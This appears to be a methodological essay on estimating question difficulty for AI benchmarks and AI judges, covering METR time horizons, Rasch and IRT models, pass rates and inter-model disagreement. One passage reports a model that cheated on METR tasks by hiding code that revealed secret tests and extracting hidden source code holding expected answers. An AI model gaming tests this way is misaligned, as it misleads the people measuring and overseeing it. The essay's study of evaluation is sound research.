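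Cybench results also follow first-solve time less closely for newer models. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, none solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes without hints, so time seemed to separate easy tasks from hard ones almost perfectly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests several newer models on the same 40 tasks, and some did better on the hard group than on the medium one. However, the three comparison models solved only 7 to 11 tasks each, so one or two lucky solves could reverse the order, and some of one model's failures looked like partial refusals to help with hacking. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against first-solve times, but it shows that 40 tasks can establish little when split into three groups.

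### When the proxy is an automatic scorer

Each METR task comes with a program that scores attempts, for instance by running tests on the submitted code. The program is itself a proxy, because METR wants to know whether the model did the task as intended, and a model can pass without doing so. The correct responses are the runs that solve the task within the rules. A cheating run that passes is a false acceptance, which lowers the program's TNR.

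METR summarises the scores as a time horizon, the human time of tasks that a model completes half the time. It fits

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task with human time $t$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with time, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

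In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
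|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest tasks at about 30 hours, so the largest figure far exceeds the length of any task the model attempted. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

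The results vary so widely because the horizon depends heavily on the success rate on long tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, and METR's curve passes through that rate and the model's success rate on 30-hour tasks. If the 30-hour rate is 40%, the horizon is 18 hours. At 60% it is 65 hours, and at 70% about 250. A scorer that wrongly accepts one long run in ten can therefore make the horizon several times longer.

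Discarding the cheating runs hides the scorer's errors. Suppose that of 100 attempts at long tasks, 20 are honest successes, 30 pass by cheating and 50 fail. The scorer rejects 50 of the 80 incorrect runs, so its TNR is 0.63. If a tester discards the cheating runs, the scorer rejects all 50 remaining incorrect runs, and its TNR rises to 1.

METR's post does not break cheating down by task length, but discarding the cheating runs left several long tasks with no data, so every run on those tasks must have been a cheating attempt. The scorer's TPR can't be measured on those tasks because they have no correct responses to accept. The error rate also depends partly on the responder and its instructions, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. A TNR measured on GPT-5.6 Sol's long runs may not apply to another model's long runs.

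Like human solve rates, the time humans take doesn't depend on the model being tested, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating could not change which tasks counted as long. If METR had defined difficulty by the model's pass rate, the tasks the model cheated on would have looked easy, and the scorer's false acceptances would have appeared in the easy group.

Human review of the same code can reveal runs that pass the tests without solving the task, but the reviewers need to know the project. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to METR's internal issues by hand, different maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, and different contractors' scores at only 50–60%. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a solution, and contractors took 8. Reviewing was always faster than solving, and easier issues generally took less time to review. The experiment did not compare the reviews with automatic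 tests, and its handful of issues would be too few to show whether the two agree less on longer tasks. A tester who wants to find out should have maintainers review both passing and failing runs in every time group.

### When to use time

Time is a better measure than solve rate for long tasks with many steps and a clear finishing point, because the solve rate would depend on an arbitrary deadline. Time separates a one-hour repair from a ten-hour one even if every engineer can do both. RE-Bench's seven research tasks have no clear finishing point because their solutions can always be improved, so all seven have the same eight-hour value and time can't rank them.

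For short factual questions, time is a weak measure of difficulty. People who know the answer give it in seconds, and thinking longer rarely helps those who don't. Because the usual method counts only successful attempts, a question that 90% of people can answer and one that 5% can answer may both have a time of ten seconds.

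## Difficulty from item response theory

Item response theory starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell holds a 1 if the model got the question right and a 0 if it didn't.

In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, the chance that model $j$ solves question $i$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from METR's time horizon. This is the formula behind contest ratings on another scale, so a model again has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and two units higher gives 88%. The unit is called a logit and equals about 174 Elo points.

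The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_i$, which sets how sharply a question separates weaker models from stronger ones:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a question with a discrimination of about 2.45. A model whose ability is half a unit below the question's difficulty succeeds 23% of the time, and a model half a unit above it succeeds 77% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the same two models would succeed 44% and 56% of the time.

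The three-parameter model adds a guessing chance $c_i$, which even a very weak model has of picking the right option:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = c_i + (1 - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

### From answers to difficulty groups

Suppose four models each answer six questions once, with these invented results:

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
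| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Models that solved it | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Maximum likelihood looks for the abilities and difficulties that make this table most probable. In the Rasch model, that happens when every expected total equals the actual total. For question $i$, which $s_i$ models solved, the condition is

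$$\sum_j \sigma(\theta_j - b_i) = s_i$$

and each model's row has a matching condition. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the average difficulty can be zero. The solution then gives the models abilities of 2.26, 1.04, −1.04 and −2.26. Q1 and Q2 have a difficulty of −1.81, Q3 and Q4 of 0, and Q5 and Q6 of 1.81. On Q5, for instance, the four models' chances are 0.61, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to the one success in the table.

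A tester who wants three difficulty groups would call Q1 and Q2 easy, Q3 and Q4 medium, and Q5 and Q6 hard.

Real fits need more data and usually a different method. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) warns that estimating all abilities and difficulties together by maximum likelihood is inconsistent, meaning the error may not vanish as the table grows, because each new person or question adds another number to estimate. In a table this small, the estimates are too far apart, but their order is unaffected.

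### Whether it matters which models fail

Only the strongest model solved Q5, and only the weakest solved Q6. The fit still gave the two questions the same difficulty.

When the table is complete, the Rasch model can't use the abilities of the models that passed or failed each question to rank the questions by difficulty. This is a problem for a common argument for IRT. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, reject raw failure rates because difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing and succeeding models are. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, similarly prefer IRT to average accuracy because it estimates difficulty and ability jointly. Both groups then use the Rasch model.

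To see why, multiply the probabilities of all the cells:

$$\prod_{i,j} \frac{e^{Y_{ij}(\theta_j - b_i)}}{1 + e^{\theta_j - b_i}} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_j \theta_j r_j - \sum_i b_i s_i\big)}{\prod_{i,j} \big(1 + e^{\theta_j - b_i}\big)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the number of questions that model $j$ solved. The right-hand side depends on the individual answers only through the totals, so once the totals are known, it makes no difference which models were right. Statisticians therefore call $s_i$ a sufficient statistic for $b_i$. The expected total falls as $b_i$ rises, so a question that more models solved always gets a lower difficulty.

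Ranking questions by Rasch difficulty is therefore the same as ranking them by mean pass rate, and splitting either ranking into equal-sized groups gives the same groups, apart from ties. The same is true of Bayesian fits if every question has the same prior, meaning the same starting assumption about its likely difficulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a converse theorem, which states that if a model's total score contains all the information about its ability, the Rasch model must hold.

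The Rasch model spaces questions differently than pass rates do. For a panel of equally able models, questions with pass rates of 50% and 60% are 0.4 logits apart, but those with pass rates of 89% and 99% are 2.5 logits apart. Spacing is central to the study by Sun and colleagues, who look for gaps in the range of difficulty a benchmark covers. It matters much less to someone who only sorts questions into groups.

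The Rasch model is especially useful when answers are missing because, like contest ratings, it can distinguish questions that have the same pass rate but different solvers. With the abilities above, a question solved by one of the two who attempt it has a difficulty of 1.65 if those two are A and B, and −1.65 if they are C and D. Combining results from several leaderboards often leaves gaps like these. Rasch difficulty and mean pass rate can also differ when the number of attempts is unequal, because a model with ten attempts per question counts ten times as much in the Rasch total as a model with one, while a mean pass rate can give them equal weight.

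The richer models do take account of who succeeded. If the six questions were multiple choice with four options, a fit with a guessing chance of 0.25 would attribute D's success on Q6 to luck and treat Q6 as harder than Q5. If the discrimination were free to vary, Q6 would get a negative value, since success on it falls with ability. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't allow negative discriminations. The best value would then be zero, which gives all four models the same chance on Q6. The difficulty would be undefined, because no level of ability would bring that chance to one half.

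Varying discrimination also makes it less clear what "harder" means. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the two-parameter model still ranks language models in the same order on every question, but can rank the questions differently for different language models. For example, question A might have a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and question B a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A language model with ability −1 would solve A 38% of the time and B 5% of the time, so B is harder for it. A language model with ability 2 would solve A 73% of the time and B 95% of the time, so A is harder for it.

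### Fitting the scale with 12 models or with thousands

Sun and colleagues fitted difficulty scales for 25 benchmarks. For the 21 that don't involve agents, they divided a public leaderboard of chat models into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. These 12 models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each answered every question 4, 8 or 32 times, with the most attempts on the smallest mathematics sets. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used published results for between 15 and 66 models, with one attempt per task. They set a fixed chance of guessing correctly for multiple-choice benchmarks, so the difficulty order of those questions can differ from their order by pass rate.

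To check the scales for the non-agentic benchmarks, they removed each of the 12 models in turn and refitted the scales. The rank correlation with the full scale averaged at least 0.97 on every benchmark, and the lowest single value was 0.91, so the scales don't depend heavily on any one model. But each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models, so the check can't show what a different panel would have produced.

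Sun and colleagues also compared the Rasch model with more complex ones. The Rasch model scored better than the two-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks under the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. On the other four, the two-parameter fits showed signs of numerical trouble. The worst case was a set of Chinese college entrance problems, where the two-parameter fit had 983 numerical failures and the Rasch fit had none. Most fits with two or three separate abilities did not converge. They conclude that the Rasch model gives the most stable estimates for their data, which seems right. This doesn't show that all questions discriminate equally well, because 12 models are very few for estimating a discrimination for each question.

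Kordi and colleagues used a larger set of results, downloaded from the Open LLM Leaderboard for six datasets, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. They fitted a Rasch model to each dataset and sorted the questions by estimated difficulty into ten equal groups. If every model answered every question in a dataset, counting the correct answers to each question would have produced nearly the same groups.

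Their attempts at richer models went badly. A four-parameter model, which also allows even the best model's chance of success to stay below 100%, put questions that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale. Either high difficulty or a low ceiling on success can explain constant failure, and the fit gave these questions a low ceiling. Adding a guessing chance made some easy questions look hard, because the fit attributed the successes on them to guessing.

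Kordi and colleagues checked their scale on two Qwen3 models outside the panel, and the accuracy of both fell as the groups got harder. They also refitted the scale on random subsets containing 25%, 50% and 75% of the panel. These refitted scales had rank correlations of at least 0.998 with the full scale. The Qwen3 test is more informative, because even the 25% subsets contain over a thousand models from the same leaderboard. But the two Qwen3 models have only 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show whether the groups would be in the right order for a much stronger judge.

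### Where the assumptions fail for language models

IRT in this form assumes that one ability governs success on every question. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) tests this assumption separately for each subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. In college biology, the strongest common factor accounts for 56% of the variation and is almost eight times as large as the second. In abstract algebra, the strongest factor accounts for 26% and is less than twice as large as the second. A single ability therefore summarizes the biology results reasonably well but the algebra results poorly.

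A simpler check by Sun and colleagues points to a similar difference between benchmarks. They counted how often a generally weaker model did better than a stronger one on a single question. This happened in 4% of comparisons on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and in 26% on the medical benchmark MedQA. Some of these reversals are due to chance, especially on MedQA, where each model had only four attempts per question.

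The answers must also be independent once ability is taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* explains that language models' answers may not meet this condition, even though the models don't remember one question while answering the next, because two questions can depend on the same extra skill. Success on one then predicts success on the other, even among models of equal ability.

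Shared ancestry creates the same problem between models. Suppose 60 of the 100 models in a panel are fine-tuned versions of one base model and have all inherited its mistake on a question that the other 40 solve. The pass rate is 40%, which puts the question among those that are hard for models in general, although it may be easy for a judge from a different family. Adding another hundred versions of the base model would make the difficulty estimate less accurate while making it look more precise.

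Repeated attempts by one model are not independent either. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench programming problems with human difficulty labels. On hard problems, models released before September 2024 succeeded in 3.8% of attempts. If attempts were independent, these models should have solved 19.6% of the hard problems at least once in ten attempts, but they solved only 7.0%. The correlation between attempts, $\rho$, was about 0.51. By the usual formula $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$, ten such attempts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and 32 to 1.9. If other benchmarks are similar, 32 attempts measure a panel model's own success rate well but add little information about how hard the question is for other models. In that case, a fit that treats the attempts as independent, as the one by Sun and colleagues does, will understate its uncertainty.

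The population of models also changes. A difficulty scale stays valid only if questions keep the same relative difficulty for old and new models, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. In METR's data, the success rate on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 37 points a year afterwards, while progress on the shortest tasks stopped. A single rising ability can explain this pattern, even if newer models have the same profile of strengths as older ones. Meng and colleagues fitted a Rasch model with one such ability, and it predicted a rise of 39 points a year for the 15-to-60-minute tasks. Success on the shortest tasks was already near 100%, while medium-length tasks were in the range where success rises fastest with ability.

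On LiveCodeBench, they found a smaller change that a single ability does not explain. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 did better than predicted by about 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. Much of the effect came from OpenAI's models. Leaving them out reduced the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. An older panel would thus make the hard problems look somewhat harder than they are for newer models. But the easy and hard problems are about 3 logits apart, so a shift of this size would not change broad difficulty groups.

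Questions that every model or no model solves cause a more basic problem. If no model solves a question, the expected total has to be zero, which no finite difficulty can produce. A Bayesian fit returns a finite difficulty, but it depends on the prior and the number of attempts. With the four abilities from the worked example and the prior that Sun and colleagues use, the most probable difficulty of an unsolved question is 1.3 after one attempt per model and 3.2 after eight, even though the question is the same. All unsolved questions with the same number of attempts also get the same difficulty, so the fit can't rank them.

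Questions with nearly identical results can also stop the software from working. Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a standard IRT package, on results from 2,211 leaderboard models, and it failed to converge on the four largest of six benchmarks.

### When repeated attempts become a pass or a fail

Some testers run each model several times on a question and record a single pass if at least half the attempts succeed. On a hard question, this can throw away most of the information. Models that succeed in 0, 1 and 3 of 10 attempts all get a fail, although the counts suggest that they differ in ability.

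Meng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true discrimination was 1.0. The fitted estimate was 0.49 when they reduced the attempts to a single pass or fail, and 0.83 when they used the number of successes. They attribute the low estimate to the many hard questions that nearly every model fails, because results on those questions hardly vary with ability. A tester who drops questions with low estimated discrimination as uninformative would therefore drop hard questions that do separate strong models from weak ones.

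The distortion can also go the other way. If two models succeed in 40% and 60% of independent attempts, they get at least five successes out of ten 37% and 83% of the time, so the pass-or-fail version exaggerates the difference between them. The size and direction of the error depend on where the panel's abilities lie relative to the question. Recording the number of successes and attempts avoids the problem and requires no extra attempts.

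### A scale that fits its own panel

An IRT difficulty describes how hard a question was for the models in the panel. Kordi and colleagues used leaderboard models from 2025 or earlier. Sun and colleagues wanted a wide range of ability, so their 12 models include several small or old ones. Weak models help separate easy questions from medium ones, but they add almost no information about the hardest questions, where a current judge is most likely to fail.

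Suppose a validation set has 100 questions, split by difficulty into ten equal groups, and an old panel solved none of the hardest 20. A current judge could solve 10 of those 20 and all of the other 80. It accepts 95% of correct responses to questions it could solve and 50% of correct responses to the rest. If the scale ordered the questions correctly for this judge, its TPR would be 0.95 in the first nine groups and 0.50 in the tenth. But the old panel's results can't order the 20 unsolved questions, so they fall into the last two groups by chance. Assuming each question has the same number of correct responses, the judge's TPR is then about 0.73 in both groups, so the drop in TPR appears one group too early and at half its true size.

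More attempts by the same panel would help little, since its models fail on all 20 questions nearly every time. The scale needs stronger models, but they don't have to answer the whole validation set because the Rasch model can handle missing answers. Sun and colleagues place new questions on an existing scale by holding the models' abilities fixed and estimating only the new difficulties. A tester can do the reverse for a new model, estimating its ability from questions with known difficulties near the top of the old scale. The tester can then use the new model's answers to the 20 questions to separate them by difficulty. To avoid circularity, the judge should not be one of the new models.

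## Difficulty from model pass rates and disagreement between models

Since a Rasch fit usually ranks questions in the same order as a simple count of successes, a tester who only needs difficulty groups can use the count. The mean pass rate of a question $x$ is

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

where $M$ is the number of models in the panel and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the share of model $j$'s attempts that are correct. As with the human solve rate, a higher value means an easier question.

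Zhou and colleagues used 15 models and 64 attempts per model, or 960 attempts per question. With that many attempts, random variation between them adds a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points to a question's mean pass rate. As with human panels, the choice of models can matter much more. Replacing three models that always solve a question with three that never do lowers its mean pass rate by 20 points.

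The mean pass rate requires an answer key. Some testers use disagreement between models instead, because certain forms of it need no key. They expect models to agree on the right answer to an easy question and give different answers to a hard one.

### Measuring disagreement

The variance of correctness does need a key. It gives each model a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and takes the variance of the scores. If a share $p$ of the models are right, their scores are $1-p$ above the mean and the other models' scores are $p$ below it, so the variance is

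$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.09 when either 10% or 90% of the models are right. It peaks at 0.25 when half are right and falls to zero when all or none are.

Counting the distinct answers needs no key, and neither does entropy, which also reflects how evenly the models spread over those answers. If a share $q_k$ of $M$ models give answer $k$, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

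It is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when every model gives a different answer. Here are five invented questions, each answered once by ten models, where A is correct:

| Answers | Pass rate | Variance of correctness | Distinct answers | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.9 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 5 A, 5 B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 1 A, 3 B, 3 C, 3 D | 0.1 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.57 |
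| 1 A, 9 B | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 10 B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Variance of correctness is highest for questions that about half the models solve, and it is equally low for questions that nearly all models solve and questions that nearly all models fail. Entropy separates these two cases when the models give many different wrong answers, as in the third row, but not when they share one wrong answer. The question that every model gets wrong has the lowest disagreement in the table on all three measures.

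Sorting questions by variance can completely hide a drop in a judge's TPR on hard questions. Suppose the pass rates in a validation set are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge's TPR rises in a straight line from 0.50 on the hardest questions to 0.95 on the easiest. The lower-variance half contains the questions with pass rates below 0.25 or above 0.75. If each question has the same number of correct responses, the judge's TPR is 0.725 in both halves.

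When models make several attempts each, the tester must also say which variance to use. The total splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{Var}_j(p_j) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is model $j$'s pass rate and $\bar{p}$ is the mean pass rate. If ten models each solve a question half the time, all the variance comes from inconsistency within the models. If five always solve it and five never do, all the variance comes from disagreement between them. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but the models differ in ability on the question only in the second case.

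### When models share a wrong answer

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models making the same error. A user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking because the distance is short, even though that would leave the car at home. A tester who looked only at whether the models agreed would call this an easy question.

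Such agreement is common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. The answers from a panel of strong models from several companies may therefore be less independent than they seem.

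Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are to models in general. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the pairs still scored about 0.14. Part of this may reflect questions that are hard for both models, since Tieman and Markou calculated chance from each model's overall error rate.

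If nine out of ten models choose the same wrong option, entropy is low whether they learned a misconception from similar training data or the option was designed to mislead. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. These seven questions are in the hardest group by mean pass rate but among the easiest by entropy.

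Repeated answers from a single model don't reliably expose the problem either. Ding examined which of 46 graduate-level science questions GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong with the same answer. On those questions, GPT-4.1's agreement with itself averaged between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on which Claude model it was paired with, and the Claude models' averaged between 0.70 and 0.87. The samples are very small, with only 12 questions in one comparison. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) attributes nearly all the wrong consensus in the open-weight models it tested to a stable preference for one wrong answer. Drawing more samples from a model with such a preference only gives a more precise measure of that preference.

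Judges also share errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 check statements, and on all three datasets they agreed on wrong verdicts more often than chance would predict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked judges repeatedly which of two responses was better. For Qwen3 judges, errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Under the statistical model that fits their data, a judge with a correlation of 0.95 that is wrong on 32% of cases would vote wrongly all five times out of five on about 30% of all cases, so its votes would be split on very few of the cases it gets wrong.

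Mixing models improves an estimate of difficulty less than the number of models suggests. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges had to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. The two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or o3, so a panel with more GPT-6 models would show less disagreement on the same runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 also changed their answers between passes on most runs, so some of the disagreement was noise. A tester can estimate this noise by having each model answer several times, and can limit the effect of model families by giving each family equal weight.

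### The same 15 models as responders and judges

Zhou and colleagues tested in detail how judges' error rates change with mean pass rate. They used 15 models: GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The models answered 2,347 mathematics questions, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning questions. The mathematics questions range from primary-school word problems to olympiad problems, and the other two sets are multiple choice.

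The researchers drew eight of each model's 64 attempts at a question for judging, four correct and four incorrect where possible. Each of the 15 models then judged the selected responses from all 15. The researchers sorted the questions in each subject into quartiles by mean pass rate.

TPR fell steadily from the easiest quartile to the hardest in all three subjects and across model families, meaning these judges rejected more correct responses on harder questions. TNR showed no clear trend, so the judges didn't consistently accept more incorrect responses as difficulty rose.

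The proposed explanation is that judges often solve the question themselves and compare answers. In one example, two people swap randomly chosen coloured balls between their bags, and the responder correctly gives 1/3 as the probability that the bags end up the same. GPT-4o, as the judge, got 1/5 and rejected the response. Only 7.5% of the panel's attempts at this question were correct.

To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read the explanations that GPT-4o gave with its verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct response in the hard set, and the share was lower on easier questions. This suggests that the judge's own mistakes explain a large minority of the rejections. The other 61% have a different cause or contain mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed, and the figure covers only GPT-4o as a judge.

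### Stronger responders make errors that are harder to catch

TNR depended much more on which model wrote the response. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, its TNR was 0.68 on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 on solutions by Qwen3-32B, so it accepted 83% of the stronger model's wrong solutions. For this comparison, the researchers kept only questions on which every model had made at least one error, so the drop can't come from the stronger model having failed on different questions.

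Weak models' wrong responses often contain errors that are easy to spot. In one response, Llama-3.1-8B stated that an even prime plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even a few lines later. GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong responses for contradictions of this kind, basic errors in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers, and found fewer of these problems in responses from stronger models. When a strong model is wrong, it is more likely to have overlooked a case early on and reasoned correctly from there.

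A difficulty group's TNR therefore depends on both how hard its questions are and which models wrote its wrong responses. The finding of "no clear trend" in TNR may not hold for a different mix of models.

How much a better judge helps also depends on question difficulty. On mathematics questions with mean pass rates between 0.4 and 0.5, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own solve rate. On questions with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.3, it levelled off at about 0.65. But even the best solvers in the panel got no more than about 60% of these harder questions right, so the plateau is weak evidence of how a judge that can solve nearly all of them would perform.

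These models are now old, and most of them judged without extended reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis with two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, in thinking mode, where the model writes a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. TPR again fell on harder questions, but this time TNR fell too, in all three subjects. Current judges usually reason at length, so this result probably applies better to them, though it comes from only two models. In a further test with Qwen3-235B, a larger model without extended reasoning, TPR again fell on harder mathematics questions and TNR again fell when the responders were stronger.

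### Judging worse than chance

On hard language-reasoning questions, the judges' balanced accuracy was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. An appendix attributes this to the judges solving the question themselves and comparing answers. A short calculation shows when this is enough to push balanced accuracy below 0.5.

Suppose a judge accepts a response only if it matches the judge's own answer. Let $q$ be the chance that the judge solves the question, and $s$ the chance that, when both are wrong, the judge and the responder choose the same option. Then

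$$\text{TPR} = q, \qquad \text{TNR} = q + (1-q)(1-s)$$

and balanced accuracy is below 0.5 whenever

$$q < \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If wrong answers are random and there are $k$ options, then $s = 1/(k-1)$ and the threshold is exactly $1/k$, so such a judge performs below chance when it solves questions less accurately than random guessing would.

Many of the language-reasoning questions have only three answer options, so their threshold is one third. The hard group consists of questions with mean pass rates below 0.3, and the judges are the same models that set those pass rates. The judges' average solve rate on the hard three-option questions is therefore necessarily below the threshold. The knowledge questions have up to ten options and a threshold of about 0.1, which fits the appendix's observation that the problem does not occur there.

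For a judge that never solves a three-option question, the appendix gives a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 0.5. It attributes the correct rejections to cases where the judge and the responder pick the same wrong answer. This seems to be a slip, because the judge would accept those responses and correctly reject the ones where the two pick different wrong answers.

Shared errors make this problem worse by raising $s$. If a judge and a responder gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, as Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on four-option questions, the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.375. A judge that solved none of the questions would then have a TNR of 0.4 and a balanced accuracy of 0.2.

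### Estimating difficulty without an answer key

To estimate difficulty without an answer key, Zhou and colleagues drew eight answers per question from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and computed the normalised entropy of those answers. When they regrouped the questions by this estimate, TPR still fell as estimated difficulty rose, and TNR still showed no consistent trend.

This is encouraging, because eight samples from a small model take very little compute. But the estimator gives a difficulty of zero to any question on which all eight answers agree, even if all eight are wrong. The main trend can still hold if questions with eight wrong answers are a minority in the easy group. Even then, some of the questions on which a judge is most likely to be confidently wrong end up in the group where a user would trust the judge most.

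The scale also depends on the answer format. Eight answers to an open mathematics question can all differ, which gives an entropy of 1. With four options the maximum is 0.67, and with three it is 0.52. If a tester pooled formats and split the questions at fixed entropy values, three-option questions could never reach the upper part of the scale, however hard they were. Sorting questions within each format avoids this.

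### A test set made of split verdicts

Researchers can also use disagreement between models to choose which responses go into a test set. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a standard set and a hard set for testing answer-checkers. These are models that compare each response with a reference answer, as GPT-5 does in *KCSAT-ML*.

For the hard set, 18 open models wrote about 1.45 million responses, and five language models checked them against the reference answers. The researchers kept responses on which the five split three to two, sampled 2,000 of them across subjects and sources, and had at least two people label each one. After they removed unsuitable cases, 1,000 responses remained, 291 correct and 709 incorrect.

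This method has a real advantage over pass rates. It selects individual responses that are hard to check, whereas a pass rate measures how hard the question is to solve. But the selection shapes the results, as the accuracies show:

| Checker | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| The five selecting models, on average | 91.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, one of the five | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
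| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 70.6% |
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0% | 70.9% |

When the five models split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy must be between 40% and 60%. The actual average is slightly above 60%, so some verdicts must have changed between the selection and the final test. The fall from 91% to about 60% still follows mostly from the rule for choosing responses, so it is not an independent measurement of how badly these five models do on hard cases.

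The rule also makes comparisons with other checkers unfair. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b are equally accurate on the standard set but 16 points apart on the hard one, which contains only responses on which Qwen3-32B and the other models used for selection disagreed. But being used for selection can't explain every drop in accuracy, since Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o weren't used and both lost more than 20 points.

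The hard set over-represents incorrect responses that some checkers accept. Yan and colleagues attribute the surplus of incorrect responses to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. The set therefore mainly tests the true negative rate (TNR), and strict checkers get higher plain accuracy on it. That probably explains why math-verify improves on the hard set, since even a checker that rejects everything gains 21 points.

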